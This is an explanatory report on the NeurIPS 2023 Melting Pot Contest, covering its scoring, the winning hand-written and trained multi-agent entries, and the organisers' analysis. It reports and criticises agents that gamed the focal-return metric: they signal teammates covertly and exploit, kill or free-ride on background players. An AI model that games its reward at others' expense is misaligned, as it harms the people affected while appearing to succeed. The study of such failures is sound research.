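# The NeurIPS 2023 Melting Pot Contest: results, winning entries and the organisers' report

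## What the contest tested and how entries were scored

In the 2023 Melting Pot Contest, teams built groups of game-playing agents and earned points for how well those agents did among players they had never met. A set of hand-written rules won, ahead of agents that had learned by trial and reward. The organisers concluded in their report, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), that the score had rewarded some antisocial play as well as the cooperation they had set out to measure.

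The contest was part of NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. Researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, organised it. Google DeepMind and the foundation funded it, and AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, ran the submission servers and leaderboard. AIcrowd's launch post, *Welcome to MeltingPot Challenge 2023* (2023), gave 10 August as the starting date, but the organisers moved the start to 31 August and later extended the deadline for entries to 18 November. The conference session took place on 15 December.

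AIcrowd (2023) offered prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 on its contest page, along with up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to bring in people who might otherwise have stayed away. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) required winners to release their entry's code under an open-source licence before collecting the money.

The organisers work in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. They were interested in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so cooperation benefits the players but is hard to achieve. Earlier contests had covered single skills such as negotiation or teamwork. Trivedi and colleagues wrote in the conference programme that their contest differed in having mixed motives, unfamiliar co-players, several game worlds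 and larger groups of players.

The organisers informally defined cooperative intelligence as the extent to which an agent can reach its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", in many environments and with many kinds of other agents. By social welfare they meant the sum of the rewards of everybody in the game, including strangers. They also hoped for what they call differential progress, which means advancing skills that help cooperation more than they help anything else. Some skills that help cooperation also have other uses. For example, an agent that can make credible commitments can use them for a peace agreement or for a threat.

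### A familiar world with unfamiliar players

Melting Pot is a suite of more than 50 small two-dimensional game worlds, built mainly by researchers at DeepMind to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared world. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) calls each world a substrate, meaning the map, objects and rules without the players. Teams could train on the contest's four substrates for as long as they liked. For each substrate, they then submitted a focal population, the agents whose rewards would count towards the score.

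At test time, the organisers placed a team's agents, called focal agents, in a substrate with a background population of players that the focal agents had not met in training. A scenario is a substrate combined with a particular background population and a set number of players from each side. Because the substrate stays the same and only the other players change, an agent that did well in training but badly in the test most likely failed to cope with the new players.

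The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* distinguishes resident mode, in which focal agents are the majority, from visitor mode, in which they are the minority. Resident-mode scenarios test whether a group keeps cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join it, while visitor-mode scenarios test whether an individual can fit into a group with its own habits. Teams did not know in advance how many of their agents would play. This matters because a policy that works for one agent can fail for ten. For example, one agent that overuses a shared resource may do little harm, but many agents doing the same can ruin it.

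A population could consist of a single agent, in which case the evaluation software filled every focal seat with a copy of it. Agents had no message channel, so they could signal to one another only through actions other players could see.

### The four substrates

Each player sees only part of the map, through a window of 11 by 11 cells that covers nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side. In three of the four worlds, players can also zap each other with a beam that removes or disables the player it hits, and its effects differ between worlds.

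*Clean Up* has seven players, who earn one point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard, more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Pollution builds up at a constant rate, and the apples stop growing once it passes a threshold. Players have to leave the orchard to clean the river, and cleaning earns no points, so each player would rather eat while somebody else cleans. If nobody cleans, the apples run out. Agapiou and colleagues report that the apples grow fastest when two players clean at once. A zap removes a player from the game for 50 steps.

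*Allelopathic Harvest* seats sixteen players in a field of 348 berry plants, at first split evenly between red, green and blue. Eating a berry of one's favourite colour earns 2 points and any other colour earns 1; by default eight players favour red and eight favour green. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour. An unripe berry's chance of ripening on each step is 5 × 10⁻⁶ × *b*, where *b* is the number of plants of its colour on the map. That chance is 0.00058 with 116 plants of each colour and three times as high, 0.00174, in a field of one colour. Everyone therefore gains if the group settles on a single colour, but the two camps disagree about which one, and every player would rather eat than plant. One zap freezes a player for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps removes the player for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

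*Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena* turns the best-known game of game theory into a world for eight players. They walk around picking up green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the game compares what the two are carrying and pays them:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
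| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting brings a higher reward in any single meeting, whatever the other player does, but two cooperators receive a total of 6 and two defectors only 2. Players can cooperate or defect by degrees. Each starts with one item of each colour, so a player that collects three more greens has four greens and one red, which counts as cooperating with a weight of 0.8. Players cannot see each other's inventories, but they can watch what others collect and choose whom to approach. After a meeting, both players sit out for 50 steps and start again with fresh inventories.

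In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms and paint walls in their own colours. Once the paint has dried for 25 steps, a wall rewards its owner at random intervals, at a rate of 0.01 per step. Players can coexist peacefully by staying in their own rooms, or they can break through walls and raid their neighbours. Two zaps permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode, and others can then claim the removed player's walls. A raider may gain a lot of territory, but it leaves its own room undefended, the walls it destroys never produce reward again, and its invasion can set off others.

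### How the organisers built the strangers

The background players were bots trained with reinforcement learning. Contestants' agents normally had to learn from the picture on their screen and the points the game awarded, whereas the bots' designers could reward them directly for chosen events inside the game. This let the designers teach a bot one simple behaviour at a time. Short scripts then combined these behaviours by specifying which one to run when a given event happened. For instance, one bot for Clean Up cleans only while other players are cleaning. Before accepting a bot, the designers ran it for 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, and they rejected it if it did not do what they had trained it to do.

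Some bots did not need a script. For Allelopathic Harvest, the designers picked agents with a strong tendency to plant one colour from a larger set of trained agents. The aggressive bots in Territory: Rooms received only the game's ordinary rewards, but became aggressive while training alongside agents that earned extra reward for zapping.

The public scenarios varied widely. In one, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve background players who all plant green, and the focal agents do best to go along with them. Another puts a lone focal agent among seven Prisoner's Dilemma players who cooperate until somebody defects on them once, then defect for the rest of the episode. In one Clean Up scenario, three visitors eat apples and never clean, so the four focal residents must do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard in time to eat. In the reverse case, three focal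 visitors meet four altruists who clean the river whatever happens. The visitors then serve the group best by eating, as Agapiou and colleagues point out, so cooperation in the contest did not always require a sacrifice.

### The score

The organisers ranked teams by focal return, the average reward per focal agent in a scenario. They did not score the background return, the same average for the background players, although their definition of social welfare included those players' rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation explained this choice in *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), saying it expected that agents in these settings would have to cooperate to earn a high return.

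Agapiou and colleagues also used focal return across the whole suite because the obvious alternative, the total reward of all players, is always zero in a zero-sum game and so is uninformative there. The contest did not have this problem, since none of its four substrates is zero-sum.

Raw returns from different worlds do not compare, because an apple and a painted wall pay on different scales. The organisers therefore rescaled each return against baselines, the results of reference agents in the same scenario:

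score = (return − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst baseline in a scenario earned 20, the best earned 120 and a team's agents earned 145. The team's score is (145 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 1.25. A return equal to the best baseline's would score 1, and a return of 5 would score −0.15. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so a very good result in one scenario can make up for a poor one in another.

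The organisers averaged these scores over the scenarios of each substrate, then averaged the four substrate scores. A scenario therefore counted for more when its substrate had fewer scenarios. Of the 22 public scenarios, nine belonged to Clean Up and three to Allelopathic Harvest, so each Clean Up scenario was worth 1/36 of the overall score and each Allelopathic Harvest scenario 1/12.

The baselines came from *Melting Pot 2.0*, in which Agapiou and colleagues tested several learning algorithms, a random player and "exploiters", which trained directly on the test scenario and so gave a rough idea of the best achievable result. At first, the contest leaderboard used the exploiter's score as the top of the scale and the random player's as the bottom. In AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the organisers called this a mistake and switched to the highest and lowest baseline scores. The two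 rules usually agree, but in the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiter had done no better than the random player, so the old rule would require dividing by zero or a negative number.

The organisers made 51 new scenarios for the later phases of the contest, but the baselines in *Melting Pot 2.0* date from 2022. Neither Trivedi and colleagues nor AIcrowd explain how the organisers obtained baselines for the new scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, a re-analysis of the contest data, state only that the scores used the Melting Pot 2.0 range. Trivedi and colleagues do mention exploiters that trained on the test scenarios, so the organisers may have trained new exploiters. If they carried over ranges from the old scenarios, a final score above 1 would not necessarily mean that a team had beaten the best baseline on the same test.

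### Phases, rules and participation

Teams faced the 51 new scenarios in stages. These were held out, meaning teams could not see their code or background players. They resembled the public scenarios but varied the mode, the number of players on each side and the mixture of bots.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 of the 51 held-out, three per substrate | 20 | 23 |
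| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 |

During development, each team could submit twice a day. Each agent ran on one virtual processor with 3 GB of memory, and the four episodes of a scenario had to finish within 15 minutes. The practice phase lasted ten days. Teams saw their scores on the twelve held-out scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, so they had feedback on almost a quarter of the final test in advance.

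For the final evaluation, each team could enter only its earlier submissions. It chose up to three and was ranked by the best of them. The larger number of episodes was meant to reduce the effect of luck, although Tešić and colleagues report that eight lower-scoring submissions ran for only 20 episodes per scenario.

AIcrowd's contest page invited solutions based on multi-agent reinforcement learning, but the official rules let participants "implement, train, and design agents in their preferred manner", provided that the agents made no outside connections during evaluation. Hand-written policies, which follow explicitly programmed rules and involve no learning, were therefore allowed.

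The contest drew more than 600 people in over 100 teams. Of these, 73 submitted agents in the development phase and 23 reached the final evaluation.

The organisers tried to make the contest easier to enter. Training on the original 88-by-88-pixel images was slow, so they supplied code that shrank each 8-by-8 tile to a single pixel, producing 11-by-11 images. In their own trials, they found no significant difference in performance. They gave computing credits to teams from underrepresented groups and teams without enough hardware. Everyone received a starter kit with a working baseline agent, and most submissions built on it.

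## How the leading entries played

A team called Marlshmallows won the contest with hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues report that the top-scoring entry used a separate hard-coded policy for each substrate, which matches Marlshmallows' methods. Second place went to rookie, a team from Xiamen University that combined reinforcement learning with some programmed behaviour, according to its own paper (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*).

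The rest of the order is less clear. In the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the organisers promise details of the top six teams but describe only five: Marlshmallows, rookie, Tess-v1, monkey_king and MeltingTeam. The conference programme by Trivedi and colleagues lists talks by eight teams in a different order, with rookie fifth.

Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1, meaning that on average they beat the best baseline. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams overlapped very little. The organisers recalculated the scores without the best and worst quarter of the episodes to check whether a few extreme results had decided the ranking. The order stayed the same, but the gaps between teams became much smaller.

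The baseline agents in the organisers' starter kit used independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward and treats the other players as part of its surroundings. Their learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change an agent's behaviour. This method does not directly reward an agent for helping others or recognising its teammates, so teams that wanted such behaviour had to add it.

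### The hand-written entries

Marlshmallows' most elaborate program was for Territory: Rooms. Each agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from its claiming beam, which paints walls from a distance. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent classes it as a background player. The agent then goes to the nearest reachable wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a background player, and repeats this until a background player enters its area. At step 70 it starts breaking through walls to reach more territory.

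The agent finds a shortest route by breadth-first search, which checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. It treats any area that a background player can zap as an obstacle. Players must wait between zaps, so the agent tracks when a background player last fired and attacks during the delay. When the agent is injured or waiting to fire again, it retreats to the reachable spot farthest from all the background players it can see.

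At the start, an agent can usually see only four of the other eight players. Marlshmallows therefore added a greeting, in which a focal agent fires its claiming beam when it and another player first see each other. Focal agents use the beam only to identify themselves and have only eight other players to greet, so the program classes anyone who fires it more than eight times as a background player.

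In Clean Up, the agents walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others become harvesters, who eat apples for the rest of the episode. Any agent that has not reached the wall by then becomes an extra cleaner. Cleaners change jobs according to what they have recently seen:

- A cleaner in the water leaves to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps.
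- It also leaves if it has seen enough other players in the water during the past 20 steps. The first cleaner and any extra cleaners need to see two others, and the second cleaner needs to see three.
- A cleaner on the grass goes back to the river if it has seen no apples for three steps.

The different thresholds help stop both cleaners from leaving at once. If a background player joins them in the river, each cleaner sees two other players there, so the first leaves to eat and the second stays. Two players are still cleaning, which the rookie team considered the best number in theory.

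The team's other two programs are simpler. For Allelopathic Harvest, Marlshmallows submitted one version that favours red berries and one that favours green. In the red version, an agent heads for the nearest ripe berry. If there is none, it replants the nearest berries of other colours as red. It zaps green players that come within range and stays out of the background players' range.

In Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents look for red resources, which stand for defection, and take green ones only when they see no red. After collecting two of either colour, an agent interacts with the nearest available player. If it cannot see one, it turns in a full circle to look, then goes back to collecting.

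These rules apply to teammates too. An agent that adds two reds to its starting pair holds three reds and one green, which counts as defecting with a weight of 0.75. When two such agents meet, each earns about 1.7 points, compared with about 2.7 if both had collected two greens instead.

monkey_king also wrote separate rules for each substrate, after first converting the image into a list of objects. The program identified the ground, the players, their colours and the direction they faced by checking a few pixels at fixed positions in each tile of the full-size image.

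Its Clean Up agents gather where the river runs down to the grass and form a line in order of arrival. At step 30, they count their teammates and divide the work:

| Focal agents | Always clean | Clean when needed | Always eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 | The rest |

An agent in the flexible role cleans when needed. It switches to eating after a period with little pollution in view, and returns to the river after a period with few apples. If a background player zaps an agent on its way to the line, the agent cannot count its teammates, so it takes the flexible role by default.

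In Territory, monkey_king's agents start defensively and become more aggressive. For the first 35 steps, an agent paints the walls of its own room and avoids using the claiming beam, which could also paint a neighbour's side. It then stands in the middle and keeps watch. If a neighbour paints the agent's walls, the agent repaints both sides in its own colour. If a neighbour starts breaking through, the agent waits at the damaged wall and zaps the intruder on entry. From step 100, it also claims unoccupied walls next to its room. From step 200, it looks for a room above its own where most walls are unclaimed, breaks in, attacks anyone inside and paints the walls.

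The team's Prisoner's Dilemma agents take the opposite approach to Marlshmallows'. They collect five resources before interacting and try to cooperate, but after five defections against them they switch to red resources and defect from then on. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent first checks whether it can zap a green or blue player without a red or grey one in range. If not, it plants red berries, and if there is nothing nearby to replant, it moves towards ripe berries. It chooses a direction by adding up the value of ripe berries on each side, with nearer berries counting for more. Agents that prefer green berries also plant red ones, but they value green berries more when deciding where to eat.

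### The trained entries

rookie's agents also start by identifying objects, but they use a trained image classifier to do it. The team labelled 1,000 randomly chosen game frames by hand and trained a neural network to recognise what each small block of the image contained. A second network processes the result and passes it to a memory layer, known as a gated recurrent unit, which carries information from earlier steps. The final layer gives a Q-value for each possible action, an estimate of the total future reward that would follow from taking it.

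To train a group, Qin and colleagues used a method called value decomposition. It estimates the value of the whole group's actions as the sum of the agents' individual Q-values:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

Each Q_i depends only on what agent *i* has seen and done. During training, the agents receive their combined reward, and the method adjusts the individual estimates until their sum predicts that reward well. This lets each agent learn how much its own actions contribute to the group's reward. After training, the agents can act separately, because the sum is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value. For example, suppose cleaning is worth 4 and eating 3 for one agent, while cleaning is worth 2 and eating 5 for another. The first agent cleans and the second eats, which gives the highest possible total, 9.

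A plain sum is limited because the value of one agent's action often depends on what the others do at the same moment. A third cleaner adds less than a second, for example, but an agent can allow for this only if it has seen the others cleaning. More flexible methods such as QMIX can combine the estimates in other ways, but they need information about the whole map during training, which the team judged too demanding and complicated for Melting Pot.

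Agents that trained only with one another sometimes learned competitive habits that harmed the group, so rookie added background players with simple programmed behaviour. The team trained small groups, with six focal agents and two background players in Allelopathic Harvest, four and one in Clean Up, and seven and one in Prisoner's Dilemma. In Territory, one agent trained alone. The team also gave the agents built-in rules, which it called prior strategies. In Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, each agent becomes either a cooperator or a defector when it enters the game and collects only the matching colour. Defectors cannot start an interaction, which reduces the risk of teammates defecting on each other.

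In Clean Up, rookie used almost no built-in rules and relied on penalties for standing in open space, an empty orchard or a clean river. The team says it came first in this substrate, apparently on an earlier leaderboard where it was in the top five overall. The team did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest because it had swapped the codes for red and blue, a mistake it discovered only on the last day. It also found that its built-in rules sometimes interfered with the memory layer's output.

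Tess-v1 relied mainly on reward shaping, which adds rewards or penalties during training to steer what agents learn. It trained its agents with PPO and changed the rewards when they learned the wrong thing. In Allelopathic Harvest, it used two sets of rewards in turn:

| Event | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Eating any berry | +1 | +1.25 |
| Replanting a berry as red | +1 | +1 |
| Replanting a berry as another colour | −1 | −1 |
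| Zapping out a player who plants another colour | +1 | +0.5 |
| Zapping out a player who plants red | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The first set of rewards gave as much for removing an opponent as for eating a berry, and the agents came to overvalue zapping. The second set cut the reward for zapping to less than half the reward for eating.

The agents also needed to train against other kinds of players, because when they trained only with copies of themselves, they all eventually planted red and unlearned zapping. Tess-v1 first trained eight focal agents alongside eight players that moved at random, then changed the mix to four and twelve so that opportunities to zap were common, even though each one earned less reward. The team could not find a good way to train two cooperating policies for the red and green camps, so it used one strongly pro-red policy for both.

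During training in Clean Up, Tess-v1's agents earned a reward of 0.1 for eating an apple. Whenever any agent ate one, each agent that had cleaned during the previous ten steps also received 0.1. This gave agents a reason to learn where cleaning helped the apples grow, since firing the cleaning beam at random earned little.

In Prisoner's Dilemma, the team encouraged cooperation by giving agents 30 points for a cooperative interaction and penalising them for collecting red resources. Its Territory rewards were harsher, with 1 point for eliminating a player, 0.75 for capturing a wall and a penalty of only 0.05 for destroying a wall. The team trained its Territory agents in four parallel games. Three had a single active agent that could explore freely among idle players, and the fourth had nine focal agents playing together.

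MeltingTeam started from the organisers' code but replaced PPO with two learning algorithms, A2C and IMPALA, which it chose for their performance and stability. Like Tess-v1, it added PopArt, a technique that keeps the estimates of future reward on a steady scale as rewards grow. This helped most in Territory, where an agent that captures many walls can suddenly earn far more than before. PopArt needed careful tuning because when it adapted too quickly, the agents settled into staying in their own rooms.

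MeltingTeam tried to create variety in its training population by giving agents "personas". At the start of each episode, an agent randomly became either prosocial, with a reward that rose with the group's average, or antisocial, with a reward that fell as the average rose. The team also used shared rewards. In Clean Up, every agent received the group's average reward, plus a bonus for each polluted block it cleaned. The bonus was smaller than the reward for an apple, so that agents would not treat cleaning as the goal.

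For Territory, MeltingTeam divided training into three stages:

1. One agent trained among eight idle players. It earned a large reward for claiming a wall the first time and a smaller one for reclaiming it, and it learned to break through walls and explore the map.
2. Two copies of this agent trained together among seven idle players. They earned rewards for new walls and for zapping each other, but paid a penalty for using their beams or being hit. The penalty on using beams reduced the number of walls they destroyed.
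3. Three or four agents trained together in the same way, which brought only small improvements.

Several of the team's other ideas did not work. The team gave the part of the network that estimates future reward a view of the whole map, but this slowed training without a clear benefit. Training with the organisers' bots from the public scenarios was also slow and did not help much. Switching scenarios between episodes made training unstable because the rewards varied too widely. The team also abandoned contrastive predictive coding, a method for learning useful summaries of an agent's observations, after problems implementing it.

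### Telling teammates from strangers

Only the focal agents' rewards counted towards the score, so an agent could gain by cooperating with teammates and competing with everyone else. To do so, it had to identify its teammates from a partial view of the map, with no message channel.

Marlshmallows' opening moves and rookie's solution in Territory are both recognition signals. rookie's agents start by painting only the middle of the wall in each of the four directions. An agent that sees another player do the same treats it as a teammate, then starts taking territory from the others. In Allelopathic Harvest, where players have a visible colour that can change, rookie planned for its agents to turn blue once the berries were all one colour. Blue was unpopular, so it would have marked them out. The team wanted its agents to avoid zapping each other, which carries a heavy penalty, while still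 defending themselves against strangers. The plan failed because the team mixed up red and blue.

The line-ups in Clean Up serve the same purpose and also help divide the work. In one scenario, the background players clean only after a focal agent has started. The organisers saw focal agents line up to identify one another, start cleaning so that the background players would too, and then switch to eating. The organisers do not name the team in the appendix, but both Marlshmallows and monkey_king used line-ups of this kind.

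These signals were reliable because every focal agent ran the same program, and the background players had finished training before they encountered it. A background player was unlikely to produce the right sequence by accident and could not learn it. The signals would be much less reliable against opponents that could study them, copy the sequence and pass as teammates.

monkey_king handled the problem differently in Prisoner's Dilemma and Territory, where its agents mostly responded to what other players did. An agent there can cooperate with a friendly stranger without knowing which side it belongs to. The drawback in Territory is that the later rules for invading rooms do not include a check for teammates.

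MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect on background players, but it found the two hard to tell apart from images alone. It instead trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, giving them 3 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome. The team judged that cooperating with everyone would usually score higher than always defecting. It wanted to teach its agents to predict other players' identities but ran out of time.

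The signals rookie used came from its built-in rules, and none of the trained entries is known to have developed such signals by learning. A programmer can write a signal and the response to it together. Agents that learn by trial and reward have to discover both, and neither is useful without the other. For example, firing a beam at a teammate earns nothing until the teammate has learned to react.

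### Why hand-written rules were competitive

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of the hand-written policies partly to the rules of each substrate, which are fairly easy for a person to understand, so a programmer can work out a sensible strategy and see which part of it to change. They suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage in games with more complicated or less obvious rules.

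The contest also made it easy to improve a program step by step. Teams could run their agents on the public scenarios, see what went wrong and change a single rule, and AIcrowd returned scores for their submissions during the contest. A programmer who saw both cleaners leave the river at once could raise one threshold and test the change immediately. A team using reinforcement learning usually had to adjust the rewards and train again, without knowing what else the new training might change. For Tess-v1, for example, the attempt to discourage zapping required new rewards and a different mix of training partners.

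This kind of tuning helped because the final scenarios were variations on the public ones. The organisers later said the two sets may have been more alike than they had expected. A rule written for a Clean Up scenario with one free rider would probably still work with two, but the rules might not have covered an unfamiliar kind of behaviour.

Hand-written agents also avoided some of the hardest parts of learning. Lining up for 35 steps in Clean Up brings no immediate reward, so an agent learning by trial and error is unlikely to discover it. Cleaning is similarly hard to learn, and Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam both had to add rewards for it, whereas Marlshmallows could specify the behaviour directly.

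The second-placed team, rookie, used agents that learned much of their behaviour, and Trivedi and colleagues found several kinds of trained agents among the eight teams that beat the best baseline. The ranking therefore does not show that hand-written rules were better in general. The teams also differed in skill, time and computing power, so the results cannot separate the effect of a method from that of the team using it. Marlshmallows' results were uneven across the substrates, and its focus on its own side often left the background players worse off.

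## How well the entries cooperated with unfamiliar players

### Scores against the baselines

Eight of 73 teams beat the best baseline in the development phase, eight of 23 in the practice phase and eight of 23 in the final evaluation. The success rate rose from 11% to 35% because 50 teams dropped out after development. Trivedi and colleagues do not say whether the same eight teams succeeded each time.

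These results are averages, so a team could score above 1 by doing very well in a few scenarios, even if it fell short of the best baseline in many others. In their 2024 report, the organisers still saw plenty of room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios.

Tešić and colleagues analysed 26 entries from twelve teams and found an average normalised score of about 1.20, with a standard deviation between entries of about 0.33. They weighted every scenario equally, unlike the contest ranking, so these scores do not correspond directly to contest places. They also found no trend in the agents' performance against unfamiliar players over the 80 episodes of the evaluation.

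The teams finished in the same order when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of the runs, so the ranking did not depend on a few lucky episodes. The gaps narrowed, however, so part of the leaders' margin came from episodes with unusual results. Because this check kept every scenario and substrate, we cannot tell from it whether the same teams would have led in a different selection of games. This matters because the top two had very uneven results.

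### How unfamiliar the test was

The organisers describe the contest as a test of zero-shot generalisation, meaning that agents had to do well with new players without practising with them first. The agents could not train in the held-out scenarios, but their designers could prepare for those scenarios in several ways.

During the practice phase, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios. Each team could submit twice a day for ten days, so it could try up to 20 versions and keep the one that scored highest. AIcrowd told teams that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final ones, so the scores would help them predict their final results.

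Only the best of each team's final entries counted, so a team that could not decide between a cautious agent and an aggressive one could enter both.

The similarity between the public and final scenarios also helped. The organisers planned some similarity by building both sets from the same classes of scenario, but the sets may have been more alike than they expected. Some of the unfamiliar players may not have been new, because the background players were either identical to those in the earlier Melting Pot papers or built in the same way.

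The number of successful teams may therefore have stayed at eight because the agents coped well with new players, or because the new players behaved much like the old ones. The organisers would have needed a further test with clearly different players to tell which. The results are better evidence that agents could handle new combinations of familiar behaviour, such as a different number of free riders in Clean Up, than that they could handle unfamiliar players in general.

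### What happened to the background players

The organisers expected that entries would need to cooperate to earn a high focal return. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page gave two examples of such cooperation, which were coordinating on outcomes that are good for the whole group and sanctioning players who defect.

Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that these agents had overfitted to the score, doing well for themselves and their teammates but failing to cooperate with anyone else. The problem was especially severe among the hand-written entries.

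A single meeting in Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. If a focal agent and a background player both cooperate fully, each earns 3. If the focal agent defects, it earns 5 and the background player earns nothing. Their combined reward falls from 6 to 5, but the contest score would count only the focal agent's gain of 2, not the background player's loss of 3.

The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they had not allowed for hand-written entries. Some teams that used learning also wanted to exploit this difference. Qin and colleagues, the rookie team, wanted their Prisoner's Dilemma agents to cooperate with one another but cooperate only weakly with background players, or even defect against them. They found it hard to tell the two groups apart in that game. Hand-written agents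 may have harmed unfamiliar players more partly because their designers had found better ways to recognise such players.

Every team faced the same background players in the same scenarios, so differences in those players' returns must come mainly from how each team's agents behaved. Agents could lower these returns by exploiting cooperators, but also by punishing defectors, which the foundation counted as cooperation. An average over many scenarios doesn't distinguish between the two, so the organisers also watched videos of the top 12 submissions.

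In one video, from Territory, two focal agents work together to kill the only background player and then share the land. The organisers call this antisocial. It would be easier to defend if the background player had attacked first. In the public scenarios, a lone background player was either an aggressor or a bot that did nothing, and the organisers do not say which kind this one was. Marlshmallows' agents, at least, followed rules that made them attack any background player they could reach, whether or not it was aggressive.

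Killing a background player might barely change the total reward, because a painted wall yields the same reward whoever owns it. If the focal agents take over the dead player's walls without destroying any, they gain roughly what that player would have received. The loss shows clearly only in the background return.

The Clean Up case is harder to judge. Focal agents clean just long enough to get the background players to start cleaning, then only eat. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* notes that this outcome is not necessarily antisocial. If the background players keep the river clean, apples keep growing and the group may do well. But the background players do the unrewarded work of cleaning while the focal agents collect the reward. The background players were also unusually cooperative because they could not learn to stop cleaning.

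The organisers had expected Clean Up to discourage this kind of specialisation. A team did not know how many of its agents would play, so the organisers thought it would be more reliable for every agent to spend some time cleaning and some time eating. Marlshmallows and monkey_king were still able to specialise because they assigned jobs after their agents had lined up.

### Uneven results across the four games

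The top two teams did extremely well in a few substrates and very badly in others. They could still rank highest because the contest averaged the scores from the four substrates. For example, a hypothetical team that scored 2.4 and 1.8 in two substrates but 0.5 and 0.3 in the others would average 1.25. It would count as beating the best baseline even though it lost to that baseline in half of the substrates.

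Trivedi and colleagues thought the likely cause was that teams had overfitted their agents to certain substrates. That does not fully explain rookie's results. According to Qin and colleagues, the team did especially well in Clean Up and Territory and about as well as the other top teams in Prisoner's Dilemma. Its poor result in Allelopathic Harvest came from a programming error that mixed up red and blue.

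Marlshmallows, the overall winner, was weak in Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because its rules made its agents prefer to defect, even against each other, and many background players punished defection. In three of the six public scenarios, the focal agents visited players who stop cooperating for good after one, two or three defections against them. A visitor who defects against such players gains briefly, but then they keep defecting in return.

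The organisers noticed that entries that did better in Prisoner's Dilemma seemed to score lower overall. This is awkward for a contest about cooperation, because players in that game choose most directly between cooperating and defecting.

### Estimating abilities from the scores

An overall score doesn't show whether an agent did well by cooperating or by some other means. To try to find out, two analyses labelled each scenario with the demands it places on an agent, then compared an entry's results in scenarios with and without each demand.

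Trivedi and colleagues made the earlier attempt, profiling eight entries. Each profile covered the entry's skill in each of the four substrates, its performance as a resident and as a visitor, its ability to defend itself, and its flexibility. Team 1, which led overall and so was presumably Marlshmallows, did worst in Prisoner's Dilemma but was generally very good as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility. Team 11 was weak in most respects but had the highest estimated skill in Allelopathic Harvest. Half of these abilities are skill at one particular game, so the profiles provide little information about cooperation itself.

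Tešić and colleagues, who included some of the organisers, therefore concentrated on demands related to cooperation. They started with 16 yes/no labels for each of the 51 final scenarios. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism all applied to the same set of scenarios, and teaching and sanctioning both applied to another set, so the researchers kept one label from each group. They then dropped every demand that was not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

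Seven demands remained: prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity. The names need some caution, because an entry's "teaching" ability could just as well be its ability to sanction, which the data cannot separate from teaching. "Visitor" mainly means that the focal agents were in the minority.

The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven factors, one for each demand:

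expected score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

Each demand's factor is the entry's ability to meet it when the demand is present, and the entry's base chance when it is absent. The base chance is a single number for how well the entry does without that demand. Because the factors are multiplied, each weak factor lowers the whole result, and strength in one ability does not cancel out weakness in another.

To estimate these numbers, the researchers averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Most entries had 816 such results. The researchers fitted a separate model to 80% of each entry's results and tested its predictions on the rest. They drew conclusions only from entries whose model explained more than a quarter of the variation in the test results. These included all three entries from Team 1.

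The table below gives the estimates for one of those entries, which the organisers identified as the best overall. The last column applies the formula to a scenario with only that demand. Under the model, each estimated quantity has a 94% probability of lying within the range shown.

| Demand | Estimated ability | 94% range | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0.974 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.33 |
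| Forgiveness | 0.803 | 0.65–0.97 | 0.28 |
| Teaching | 0.767 | 0.61–0.93 | 0.26 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.20 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.419 | 0.30–0.55 | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.14 |
| Time pressure | 0.394 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.14 |

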